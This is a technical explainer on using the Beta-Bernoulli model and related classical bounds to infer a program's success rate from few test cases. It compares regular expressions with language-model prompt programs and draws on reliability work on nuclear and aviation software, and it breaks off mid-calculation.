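# Inferring a program's success rate from a few test cases with the Beta-Bernoulli model

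## What is being inferred, and why a test is like a coin toss

The Beta-Bernoulli model estimates an unknown probability from a record of successes and failures. It treats each outcome as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias, which statisticians call a Bernoulli trial. It represents an observer's beliefs about the bias with a Beta distribution, a type of probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and each new success or failure shifts that distribution. For a computer program, the tosses are test cases and the bias is the proportion of inputs the program will handle correctly in use. Software engineers have reasoned about reliability this way since the 1980s, often for safety-critical systems that had to pass thousands of tests in a row, but the same arithmetic applies to a program that has passed only three.

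*Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of two programs that decide whether a string of characters is a valid phone number. One is a regular expression, a formal pattern that a matching routine compares with the string. The other is an instruction in plain English that a large language model applies to each string. Suppose both programs answer correctly on the same three test strings. The question is how far to trust each of them on the next thousand.

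Most programmers would probably trust the regular expression more than the prompt. The two test records are identical, so the extra trust must come from what the programmer already believed about regular expressions and prompts. The model represents that belief with numbers.

### Task, program and success rate

Zheng and colleagues define a task as a probability distribution T over instances, each of which pairs an input x with its correct output y. For the phone-number job, the instances are the strings that people will type, each paired with the right yes or no, and their probabilities match how often they occur in real use. Because these frequencies are part of the task, two companies with the same rules for a valid number but customers in different countries have different tasks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, similarly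 describe reliability in general as a property of a product in a particular environment, and note that one operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Engineers call the distribution of inputs in use the operational profile.

A program f turns an input into an output. On a single instance it is either correct or not, which the indicator 1(f(x) = y) records as 1 or 0. The success rate θ is the average of that indicator over the task:

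θ = E[ 1(f(x) = y) ], with (x, y) drawn from T.

Suppose the regular expression is wrong only on numbers with an extension, and 4% of the strings in deployment have one. Then θ = 0.96. Papers on software reliability usually report 1 − θ instead, calling it the failure probability or the "probability of failure on demand". *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) uses the letter θ for the failure probability, so its θ corresponds to 1 − θ here.

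### What counts as code and what counts as a prompt

Zheng and colleagues sort programs by what runs at deployment. A symbolic program, such as a Python script or a regular expression, runs on an interpreter for a formal language. A prompt program is a natural-language instruction that a language model carries out anew for each input. It includes the choice of model and settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Changing the model therefore creates a new program with its own success rate, even if the prompt stays the same.

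Whether a program is a symbolic program or a prompt program doesn't depend on who wrote it. If a language model writes a Python function and a company deploys it, that function is a symbolic program, so a finding about prompt programs is not a finding about AI-written code. The same prompt can lead to either kind. Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that solves some problem. If a developer keeps the one function that comes back and runs it on new data, the program is code. If the developer instead deploys the prompt to handle each new programming problem as it arrives, the program is the prompt, its inputs are problem statements, and each function it returns is one output, right or wrong.

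The formula for θ has to change for prompt programs, because a language model may judge the same string correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so f(x) has no fixed value. Let s(x) be the probability that the program is correct on input x in any one run. Then θ is the average of s(x) over inputs, or θ = E[s(x)]. For deterministic code, s(x) is always 0 or 1. A regular expression that is right on 90% of strings and a prompt that has a 90% chance of being right on every string both have θ = 0.9. Running each program once per string can't distinguish them, however many new strings are tested, but running them repeatedly on the same string can.

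Bertolino and Strigini apply a stricter standard to non-deterministic programs, counting a program as correct on an input only if it always executes correctly on it. By that standard, the prompt just described is not correct on any string. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) instead applies the Beta model to the success probability on each input. It estimates a separate probability for each of 57 mathematics problems, updating it from a language model's short attempts at that problem. The algebra is the same as for θ, but each coin toss is an attempt by one model at one fixed problem, so the randomness comes entirely from the model.

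### Why deterministic code still gives coin tosses

A regular expression is deterministic, so it gives the same answer every time it is run on the same string. Some engineers have concluded that probability doesn't apply to software, because software fails "systematically" and not by chance. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall having that argument some thirty years earlier. It was still going on in 2015, when *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a post to the System Safety mailing list, reused a rebuttal that its writer had first used thirty years before.

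A test is still like a coin toss because which input arrives is random. Bishop and colleagues point out that a program that has failed in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur, but nobody knows beforehand which circumstances those are or when they will come up. The set of strings that the program gets wrong is fixed, and each test draws a string at random, according to how often it turns up in use. The chance of drawing a string that the program gets wrong is 1 − θ. The regular expression that mishandles extensions fails on the same strings every time, yet it passes one random test with probability 0.96, and three in a row with probability 0.96³, about 0.88.

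Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, also reply that deterministic does not mean predictable. A pseudo-random number generator follows fixed rules and reproduces its output exactly, but in practice nobody can predict that output without running it. This is true, but the argument from inputs does not depend on unpredictable programs. Even a program that an expert could trace by hand yields Bernoulli trials, provided that the inputs are drawn at random. If the programmer instead picks three favourite strings, the outcomes are fixed before the test begins, so the runs are not Bernoulli trials.

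### The assumptions behind the coin

So the model assumes that the tester draws the tests independently and from the same distribution as the deployment inputs. Both assumptions need justification. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They call independence "clearly an idealisation" but defend it because emergencies are so far apart in time that one has no lingering effect on the plant or the software when the next occurs. To get representative tests, the utility had a simulator that the parties agreed could generate emergencies with the right statistics. The plan required the software to handle 5,000 of these without a failure. Few people who test a phone-number prompt have anything comparable, and how the inference changes without it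 is a large subject of its own.

Another assumption is that each output is marked correctly. Testers call the person or program that does the marking the oracle. Bertolino and Strigini note that most authors assume a perfect oracle, and that this may be reasonable when a person inspects every result of comparatively few tests. With only three phone numbers to check, marking errors are the smallest concern.

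The test results are independent only for somebody who already knows θ. For a tester who doesn't, a pass on one string makes a pass on the next more likely, which is the reason for testing. This works only while the coin stays the same. Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902) gives the example of a game of heads and tails with a new coin at every throw, where "the past can shed no light upon the future".

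A tester who does not know θ can still judge that the order of the outcomes is irrelevant: pass, pass, fail is exactly as probable as fail, pass, pass. Probabilists call such a sequence exchangeable. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved what follows from that judgement, and de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) is the classic statement. If a sequence of passes and failures is exchangeable however far the tester might continue it, then the tester's probability for any particular run with a passes and b failures must have the form

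P = ∫ θᵃ (1 − θ)ᵇ dF(θ), taken from θ = 0 to θ = 1,

where F is some probability distribution over θ. Those are precisely the probabilities of a person who believes in a coin of unknown bias and holds the beliefs F about the bias. So nobody has to suppose that nature picked the program's success rate out of a hat. Anyone who accepts that order is irrelevant, and that the tests could go on indefinitely, has already accepted the coin-toss model and has a prior, whether or not they have written it down. What the theorem leaves completely open is which F it should be.

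The condition that the sequence could continue indefinitely is necessary. Suppose a tester knows that exactly one of two test cases will pass. Either order is equally likely, so the pair is exchangeable, but any mixture of coins would leave some chance of getting the same result twice. Drawing test cases from a short file without repeats departs slightly from the coin model in the same way. For three draws from a large file, the difference is negligible.

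A tester can also check exchangeability against how the tests are run. If a developer repairs the program after every failure, later tests run on a different program, so order matters. Order also matters if the tests run from easy to hard. When order doesn't matter, the model needs only the counts of passes and failures. In Littlewood and Wright's calculation, one failure among 6,635 demands leads to the same conclusion wherever in the sequence it occurred.

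### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The distribution F is the prior, which is what the tester believes about θ before seeing any outcome. The likelihood is the probability of the observed outcomes for each possible value of θ, which for a passes and b failures in a given order is θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood at every value of θ and rescales the product so that it adds up to 1. The result is the posterior, which is what the tester believes about θ after seeing the outcomes.

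In an example from Laplace, an urn holds two balls, and someone draws a white ball, puts it back, and draws white again. Either one ball is white or both are. Two white draws have probability 1/4 in the first case and 1 in the second, so if the two cases seemed equally likely at the start, they now have probabilities 1/5 and 4/5. The chance that a third draw is white is then 9/10. The same calculation applies to a tester who has seen a program pass two tests and thinks it is right either half the time or always. The 1/4 and the 1 are calculated from the test results, but the equal starting probabilities are the tester's assumption.

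Bishop and colleagues distinguish aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the world. For example, a program with θ = 0.8 fails on a fifth of its inputs, and nobody knows which input comes next. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about θ itself. More testing reduces epistemic uncertainty but doesn't change how often the program fails.

Thomas Bayes posed this problem in *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763). He asked for the chance that an event's unknown probability lies between two given limits, when one knows only how often the event has happened and failed. He imagined a ball coming to rest on a level table and marking the position of a line. Someone then throws a second ball many times and counts how often it stops on one side of the line. The position of the line is θ, and because the table is level, every position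 is equally likely beforehand. Richard Price, who sent the essay to the Royal Society after Bayes's death, reported that Bayes doubted whether everyone would find it reasonable to assume the same even spread for any unknown event.

Laplace was less hesitant, and *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability* (Stigler, 1986) describes his memoir as the first widely read presentation of the method. With the even prior, an event that has occurred n times without fail has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of occurring next time. This is the rule of succession, and Zabell (1989) gives its general form, (r + 1)/(m + 2) after r successes in m trials. Laplace applied it to five thousand years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. Similarly, a programmer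 who knows how regular expressions tend to fail has information that the even prior leaves out.

In reliability engineering, Littlewood and Strigini applied Laplace's rule of succession, (n + 1)/(n + 2), to development methods, to ask how much to trust a method on the next project when it has succeeded on all n earlier ones. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, gave formulas that combine the results of random tests with prior assumptions about the software. Littlewood and Wright put a Beta prior on the reactor system's probability of failure.

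### The argument about code and prompts

For three passes the rule of succession gives 4/5, and it gives 4/5 to the regular expression and to the prompt alike. Anyone who thinks that the two deserve different degrees of trust must therefore give them different priors. That is the move Zheng and colleagues make, and their argument has three premises:

1. The tests are fair draws: independent, and from the distribution of deployment inputs.
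2. Symbolic programs have an all-or-nothing prior, with most of its mass near θ = 0 and θ = 1.
3. Prompt programs have a diffuse prior, with much of its mass on intermediate and nearly perfect success rates.

Therefore a few passes certify a symbolic program and do not certify a prompt program.

The conclusion follows from the premises through the likelihood, which after three passes is θ³ for both code and prompts. This nearly rules out programs with θ near 0. If all the other programs have θ near 1, little doubt remains. But a prompt with θ = 0.9 passes three tests 73% of the time, so where such prompts are common, three passes cannot distinguish them from perfect ones. The second and third premises describe what programs are like, and Zheng and colleagues base them on measurements of 700 programs of each kind. The premise about fair draws depends on the tester, and it can fail for code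 as easily as for prompts.

Readers can check a claim that a prompt is certified only if it states a success rate and the posterior probability that θ is at least that high. Zheng and colleagues remark that a success rate of 80% is still valuable where errors are not critical. A prompt that falls well short of certification at 99% may be certified at 80% on the same three passed tests.

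## From passes and failures to a posterior

Once a tester has chosen a prior, they can calculate whether three passes support a claim of 80% or of 99%. The calculation is easy when the prior belongs to the Beta family, and easiest with the even, or uniform, prior of Bayes and Laplace. Reliability engineers often use this prior to represent ignorance. It probably doesn't match anyone's real opinion of regular expressions or prompts, but it gives a baseline for how much someone who knows nothing else about the program can learn from a test record.

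### The update

A Beta distribution has two positive parameters, α and β. Its density at θ is

p(θ) = θᵅ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵝ⁻¹ / B(α, β).

The denominator B(α, β) is the area under the curve θᵅ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵝ⁻¹ between 0 and 1, and dividing by it makes the total probability 1. A large α puts most of the probability near θ = 1, and a large β puts most of it near θ = 0. The density is flat when α = β = 1, which is the uniform prior.

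Suppose the program passes a tests and fails b. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior, and leaving out the constant, gives

θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ × θᵅ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵝ⁻¹ = θᵅ⁺ᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵝ⁺ᵇ⁻¹.

The right-hand side is another Beta curve, so the posterior is Beta(α + a, β + b). To update the prior, we add the passes to α and the failures to β. Statisticians call a prior conjugate when the posterior is in the same family, as it is here. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, interpret the parameters as imaginary data, so that a Beta(α, β) prior counts as α earlier successes in α + β trials. The uniform prior then counts as one pass and one failure.

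Littlewood and Wright defend the Beta family by arguing that beliefs should change in a homogeneous way as evidence comes in. This is a reason of convenience, since the success rates of real programs need not follow a Beta distribution.

The outcomes are exchangeable, so their order affects neither the probability of the sequence nor the posterior. Starting from the uniform prior, the probability of pass, pass, fail is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The probability of fail, pass, pass is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. Both sequences give the posterior Beta(3, 2).

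A tester can compute several quantities from the posterior. Their formulas use the shorthand s = α + a and f = β + b.

The posterior mean, s/(s + f), is also the probability that the next run succeeds. It is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed share of passes. With n = a + b tests, the prior mean has weight (α + β)/(α + β + n). For three passes and a uniform prior, that weight is 2/5, so the posterior mean is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8.

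The 95% lower credible bound is the value that θ exceeds with posterior probability 0.95. It generally has to be computed numerically, which any spreadsheet with a Beta distribution function can do.

The probability that the next m runs all succeed is the posterior average of θᵐ. It is easier to build up one run at a time. The first run succeeds with probability s/(s + f), that success adds 1 to s, and so on:

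P(next m all succeed) = s/(s + f) × (s + 1)/(s + f + 1) × … × (s + m − 1)/(s + f + m − 1).

This is larger than the posterior mean raised to the power m, because each success is further evidence that the program is good.

### Three passes under the uniform prior

The flat prior has density 1 everywhere. One pass turns it into 2θ, a second into 3θ², and a third into 4θ³, which is Beta(4, 1). The probability that θ lies below some value c is then c⁴, and the rest follows from that:

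- The mean is 4/5, as the rule of succession requires.
- The 95% lower bound solves c⁴ = 0.05, so c is about 0.47.
- The chance that θ exceeds 0.95 is 1 − 0.95⁴, about 19%.
- The chance that θ exceeds 0.80 is 1 − 0.80⁴, about 59%.

So a tester with no other information should think it somewhat more likely than not that the phone-number program is right on at least 80% of strings. This does not come close to certifying an 80% success rate. The posterior density is highest at θ = 1, a perfect success rate, but the credible range still includes 50%.

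The usual error bar is misleading for these three passes. The textbook standard error of a proportion p̂ is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which is zero when every test passes and so wrongly implies that the success rate is known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point this out for tests of language models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, and recommend either the uniform-prior posterior or a classical interval due to Wilson. In their simulations, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 tests. The Bayesian intervals achieved their stated coverage, but this was almost guaranteed on average, because the main simulation drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that these intervals assume.

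Nine passes and one failure give Beta(10, 2), with a mean of 0.83. The mean is a little higher than after three straight passes, and the lower bound is much higher, at 0.64. But the chance that θ exceeds 0.95 falls to about 10%. A tester who wants a program that is right most of the time should therefore prefer the one with nine passes and a failure, but the one with three straight passes is the better choice if the tester needs a success rate above 95%.

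| Record | Mean | 95% lower bound | Chance that θ > 0.95 | Chance that the next 100 all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 passes | 0.80 | 0.47 | 19% | 4% |
| 9 passes, 1 failure | 0.83 | 0.64 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 passes | 0.92 | 0.76 | 43% | 10% |
| 58 passes | 0.98 | 0.95 | 95% | 37% |
| 298 passes | 0.997 | 0.99 | over 99.9% | 75% |

### How many passes a claim needs

After n passes and no failures, the uniform prior leaves probability cⁿ⁺¹ below any value c. To believe with 95% probability that θ exceeds c, the tester needs cⁿ⁺¹ ≤ 0.05, or

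n + 1 ≥ ln 0.05 / ln c.

For c = 0.95 the right-hand side is 58.4, so n + 1 must be at least 59 and the program must pass 58 tests. For c = 0.99 the right-hand side is 298.07, so the program must pass 298 tests. It must pass 13 tests for c = 0.80 and 2,994 for c = 0.999.

Cutting the tolerated failure probability by a factor of ten therefore requires about ten times as many tests. Increasing confidence requires far fewer extra tests. It takes 58 passes to be 95% sure that θ exceeds 0.95, and 89 to be 99% sure.

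The tester who would have stopped after 58 tests with no failures needs 92 tests in total if one fails.

### The classical bound and the rule of three

Classical statistics reaches nearly the same numbers without a prior. It treats θ as a fixed unknown and calculates how likely a bad program would be to produce the observed results. A program with success rate c passes n tests in a row with probability cⁿ. The 95% lower confidence bound is the c at which cⁿ = 0.05, because a program with any lower success rate would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time.

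After three passes, the classical bound is 0.37, compared with 0.47 under the uniform prior. The classical method needs 59 passes to support a 95% success rate and 299 to support 99%, in each case one more than with the uniform prior. Littlewood and Wright prove that the difference is always exactly one test, however many failures there are, so the uniform prior has the same effect on the bound as one extra pass. With no failures, this follows from the formulas, which are cⁿ for the classical method and cⁿ⁺¹ for the uniform prior.

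The classical condition is (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p = 1 − θ is the failure probability. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives the 95% upper bound on the failure probability when n trials produce no failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a major injury to a blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100 across these series.

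Eypasch advises using the approximation for n above 30, but it is already close at n = 20, where it gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%. At n = 3 it gives an uninformative 100%, while the exact answer is 63%. Winkler and colleagues note that the Bayesian version with a uniform prior is 3/(n + 1).

Engineers use the rule mostly for planning. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that operate computer networks, estimates that each condition needs a few hundred runs to support a claim that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs. The rule also gives a quick check on published bounds. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that turns plain English into formal engineering models and repairs them until they pass a conformance check. It reports 604 successes in 604 cases and an exact 95% lower bound of 99.51%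 on the success rate. This agrees with the rule, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/604, or about 0.5%. The bound covers cases drawn from the same mixture of four language models, and the paper notes that it doesn't extend to arbitrary English input.

The two bounds are numerically close, but they mean different things. The credible bound means that, given this prior and these tests, θ exceeds 0.95 with probability 95%. The confidence bound describes the test procedure, under which a program with θ of 0.95 or less would pass all 59 tests less than 5% of the time. Suppose a company tests a thousand programs that all have θ = 0.94. About 26 of them will pass 59 tests in a row, and all of those will be wrongly certified as having θ above 0.95. The classical guarantee still holds, because it limits how often bad programs pass, not what share of the passing programs are bad. Estimating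 that share requires a prior for how common bad programs were before testing.

The classical bound also depends on how the tester decides when to stop. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the rule of three to decide when a language-model agent has seen enough sample conversations. If up to 2% of future conversations may reach an unfamiliar situation, 150 in a row without one are enough. The rule assumes that the tester chose the number 150 in advance, so checking after every conversation makes the 95% confidence level only approximate. The posterior depends only on the counts and the prior, so it doesn't require a sample size fixed in advance. The counts must still include any failures that came before the clean run.

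Neither kind of bound is an estimate. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one child in 250,000. Using the supposedly cautious rule-of-three bound of 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate in Bayes' rule understates the chance that she had the disorder. The bound gives a chance of less than 2%, while the posterior mean, from a prior based on medical advice, gives about 5%.

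### What a clean record implies about a long run

People who deploy a program usually care about a whole period of use. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, give a formula for this that works with any prior. After n passes, the chance that the next m runs also succeed is

E[θⁿ⁺ᵐ] / E[θⁿ],

where both averages are over the prior. Under the uniform prior the average of θᵏ is 1/(k + 1), so the chance is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

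For the phone-number program, which has passed three tests and has a thousand strings left to process, this probability is 4/1,004, or about 0.4%. A tester who wanted a 95% chance of a thousand correct answers would first need 18,999 passes, about nineteen for every string in the run. Only 298 passes were enough to certify a 99% success rate, but a program with θ = 0.99 would make an average of ten mistakes per thousand strings.

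Setting m = n gives the chance that a program that has passed n tests will pass the next n, which is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). This is 4/7 after three passes and 50.4% after 58, and it approaches one half as n grows. Littlewood and Strigini derived the continuous version in 1993. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, with every rate equally likely beforehand. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t = t₀.

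They had civil aircraft in mind, which were usually required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of a thousand aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over thirty years, so the requirement isn't absurd. But to have even odds that a system will run for another 10⁹ hours without a failure, a tester without prior beliefs would first have to watch it run for 10⁹ hours without one, which is more than 100,000 years.

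A more favourable prior shortens the test only because it already assumes most of the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system had an even chance of lasting a million hours. One prior that just meets this requirement gives the system a 46% chance of lasting that long before the test begins, so the test raises the probability by only four percentage points, to 50%.

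The details of their assumptions can be disputed, and a constant failure rate is an idealisation, but the gap they described spans several orders of magnitude and no plausible change to the assumptions closes it. Later writers said they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny this and say the limit depends on how much testing someone can do. Faster computers had by then made much longer simulated tests feasible, so they thought doubts about whether the tests were marked correctly had become more important.

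How fast a clean record loses its value also depends on what carries over from one run to the next. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous multi-stage task, where the reassuring result is that every attempt fails. In one example, the agent has failed ten times at each of four stages, and the evaluators want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The record supports that claim for at least 169 further single-stage attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps the stages it has completed.

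### When a failure interrupts the test

Littlewood and Wright studied nuclear shutdown software with a target failure probability of 0.001, and the parties wanted 99% confidence that it met this target. In the classical version, n tests without a failure are enough if 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01. Since ln 0.01/ln 0.999 is 4,602.9, the software must handle 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. With a uniform prior, the number is 4,602. The actual plan used 5,000, a round number on the safe side. Similar tests have since become established in the industry. EDF Energy's British nuclear operations have adopted methods from the University of Bristol, according to the university's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy*.

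If the software fails partway through the test, the engineers must repair it and test again, because no regulator will license a shutdown system with a known fault. The proposal at the time was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This is less strict than it sounds, because treating the software as new discards the evidence of the failure as well as the emergencies handled before it. A system whose failure probability is exactly 0.001 has a 1% chance of passing on each attempt, so it will eventually pass if its owners may keep trying.

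Littlewood and Wright keep the counts instead. With the uniform prior, one failure raises the required total from 4,602 emergencies to 6,635, and two raise it to 8,402. If the only failure comes on the first emergency, the repaired software must handle 6,634 more without another. If it comes on the 1,000th, the software must handle 5,635 more, and if it comes on the 4,602nd, 2,033 more. Starting afresh, which always requires 4,602 more, is therefore too lenient when the failure comes before the 2,033rd emergency and stricter than necessary when it comes after.

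Since only the totals matter, the engineers can also run the emergencies in any order. For the reactor, it was convenient to run them in batches, one type of accident at a time. With batches, they have to finish the whole set before counting, because the first failure in a batched order might not be the first in a random order.

*CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates policies trained by reinforcement learning, gives the classical numbers of runs needed to show a failure probability below 5% at 90% confidence: 45 with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. Each further failure adds fewer runs at first because the tester is also learning more about the rate. With 50 failures, the tester needs 1,202 runs, and the observed failure rate can be 4.2%, close to the 5% limit.

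Littlewood and Wright were uneasy about a rule that allows a system a shorter second test after it has failed the first. They attributed this leniency to the form of the requirement, which bounds the failure probability with a given confidence but doesn't limit how high that probability could be if the bound is wrong. For example, 99% confidence in a bound of 0.001 is compatible with a 1% chance that the system always fails, which would put the risk of failure in the next emergency at about 1.1%, eleven times the bound. The full posterior rules out anything so extreme. Under the uniform prior, the average failure probability after 4,602 passes is 1/4,604, well below the bound, and the chance of surviving the next thousand emergencies is 82%, compared with 37% if the failure probability were exactly 0.001.

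They therefore preferred to state the requirement as a prediction, for example a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 emergencies. Without failures this also takes 4,602 tests. With one failure it takes 9,229, so even a system that first fails on the 4,602nd emergency must handle another 4,627, slightly more than the original test. They proved that under the uniform prior a failed test always makes the next one longer, provided that the requirement covers more than one future emergency. This is because the chance of a failure in a short future run is roughly proportional to the posterior mean failure probability, (b + 1)/(n + 2). Going from no failures to one doubles the numerator, so the number of tests must roughly double to bring the fraction back down.

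Both versions assume that the repair changed nothing. This may underrate the repair, but nobody knows how much the repaired fault had contributed to the failure probability, and it may have been very little. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also followed a command and control system through repeated failures and repairs. By the 40th failure, the engineers had tested it for 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th, for about 70 times. The repairs were helping, but each improvement took more testing than the last.

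A repair can also make the software worse by any amount, and Littlewood and Wright admit that their rules don't allow for this. Fear of this was the reason for the original proposal to treat the repaired system as new. The proposal was partly reasonable, because if a repair may have changed the program's success rate, test results from before the repair are no longer safe evidence about the repaired program.

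## How the prior decides what a pass is worth

The mean success rate of 0.80 after three passes assumes a uniform prior. Testers with other priors can see the same three passes and hardly change their minds, or become nearly certain that the program is good. With so few tests, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, so the prior deserves at least as much scrutiny as the tests.

### Imagined passes and failures

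α and β act as counts of imagined passes and failures, so the larger their total, the harder the prior is to shift. A tester with a Beta(8, 2) prior reasons as if the program had already passed eight tests out of ten. Three more passes make eleven out of thirteen, which raises the mean from 0.80 to 0.85. A Beta(80, 20) prior has the same initial mean, but three passes raise it only to 0.81.

The imagined counts don't have to be whole numbers. A Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior amounts to a tenth of a pass and a tenth of a failure, so a single real pass raises the mean from 0.50 to 0.92. Even such small counts express an opinion about θ. When α and β are both below 1, the density is U-shaped, with peaks at θ = 0 and θ = 1. Under Beta(0.1, 0.1), before any test, θ has a 38% chance of being above 0.95, a 38% chance of being below 0.05, and about a 24% chance of being in between. A tester with this prior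 is quite sure that the program either nearly always passes or nearly always fails, and needs only one or two tests to find out which.

The table shows how three passes update four priors. Jeffreys's prior is one of several that statisticians have proposed for someone who knows nothing about the success rate beforehand.

| Prior | Mean before | Chance that θ > 0.95 before | Mean after 3 passes | 95% lower bound after | Chance that θ > 0.95 after |
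|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 5% | 0.80 | 0.47 | 19% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 14% | 0.875 | 0.56 | 44% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.50 | 38% | 0.97 | 0.80 | 85% |
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 7% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 12% |

The Beta(8, 2) tester starts with the highest mean but ends up the least convinced that the program is right more than 95% of the time, because the two imagined failures stay in the count. With Beta(0.1, 0.1), three passes are enough to certify a success rate of 80%, which takes 13 passes under the uniform prior. But if the fourth test fails, the mean under Beta(0.1, 0.1) drops from 0.97 to 0.74, compared with a drop from 0.85 to 0.79 under Beta(8, 2).

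### Priors meant to express ignorance

If a tester who knows nothing about θ chooses a uniform prior, the resulting beliefs depend on the scale. When every value of θ is equally likely, the values of θ², the chance that two runs both succeed, are not. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that leads to the same beliefs whichever scale the tester starts from. For pass-or-fail tests, it gives Beta(0.5, 0.5). The biologist J. B. S. Haldane's prior sets both imagined counts to zero, so the posterior mean is the observed share of passes.

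Haldane's prior gives no valid posterior when no test has failed. Its density is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which has infinite area, so it isn't a probability distribution. Statisticians call such a prior improper and accept it if the posterior is a real distribution, which here takes at least one pass and one failure. After three passes and no failures, the posterior would be proportional to θ²/(1 − θ), which has infinite area near θ = 1, so no rescaling can make the total probability 1. The formula for the mean still gives 3/3, a perfect success rate. Using Beta(ε, ε) and shrinking ε towards zero doesn't help, because the mean after a single pass, (1 + ε)/(1 + 2ε), approaches 1. In the limit, a tester would be sure the program was flawless after one test.

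Winkler and colleagues show how far these supposedly neutral priors disagree when the event has never happened. After ten trials without the event, the uniform prior puts the 95% upper bound on its probability at 24%. As the prior's two equal counts shrink toward zero, so does the bound. They conclude that such priors are not really uninformative for records of this kind. They also note that any symmetric prior gives a 50% chance that the event's probability is above one half, which few people would believe about a serious side effect of a drug.

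Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on what one already knows. In their example, radiologists have given a new contrast agent to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old risk. They instead choose a prior with the old risk as its mean and a 95% chance that the new risk is less than five times as high. The Beta distribution that fits is equivalent to 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. After the 167 patients, the mean risk is 0.022% and the upper bound is 0.11%.

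This is an improvement on the rule of three, but the estimated risk is suspiciously low. It is about a seventh of the old agent's risk, even though the old agent would probably have caused no reaction in 167 patients either, since the expected number was only a quarter of a reaction. The estimate is so low because the prior's tiny count of 0.042 concentrates probability near zero. Before anyone treated a patient, this prior gave about two chances in three that the risk was below one in a million. The radiologist stated only a mean and one upper limit, and the choice of a Beta distribution determined the rest of the prior. The same can happen to a tester who fits a Beta prior to two plausible-sounding opinions about prompts.

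### Why a Beta prior cannot describe a perfect program

Some programs have no mistakes, so their θ is exactly 1. A short regular expression for phone numbers may be one of them. No Beta prior can give this possibility a positive probability, because a Beta distribution measures probability as area under a curve, and there is no area above a single point. The curve can concentrate near θ = 1, but the probability that θ is exactly 1 is zero before the tests and remains zero after any number of passes.

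This hardly matters for the next run, but it does over many runs. After three passes, a tester with the Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior expects the next run to succeed with probability 97%. The chance that the next thousand runs all succeed is 55%. It is 28% for the next million and 14% for the next billion, and keeps falling towards zero. Someone who gives the regular expression a fair chance of being right should expect the decline to level off.

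The remedy is to put a lump of probability, called a point mass, on θ = 1. A tester can put another on θ = 0, for programs that never work, and spread the rest over the values in between. Suppose the tester puts 45% on θ = 1, 45% on θ = 0, and spreads the other 10% uniformly between them. These percentages, and those in the next example, illustrate the arithmetic and aren't estimates of how often real programs are perfect.

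To update this prior, the tester multiplies each part by its probability of producing three passes. That probability is 1 for a perfect program and 0 for one that never works. For the uniform part it is the average of θ³, or 1/4. So

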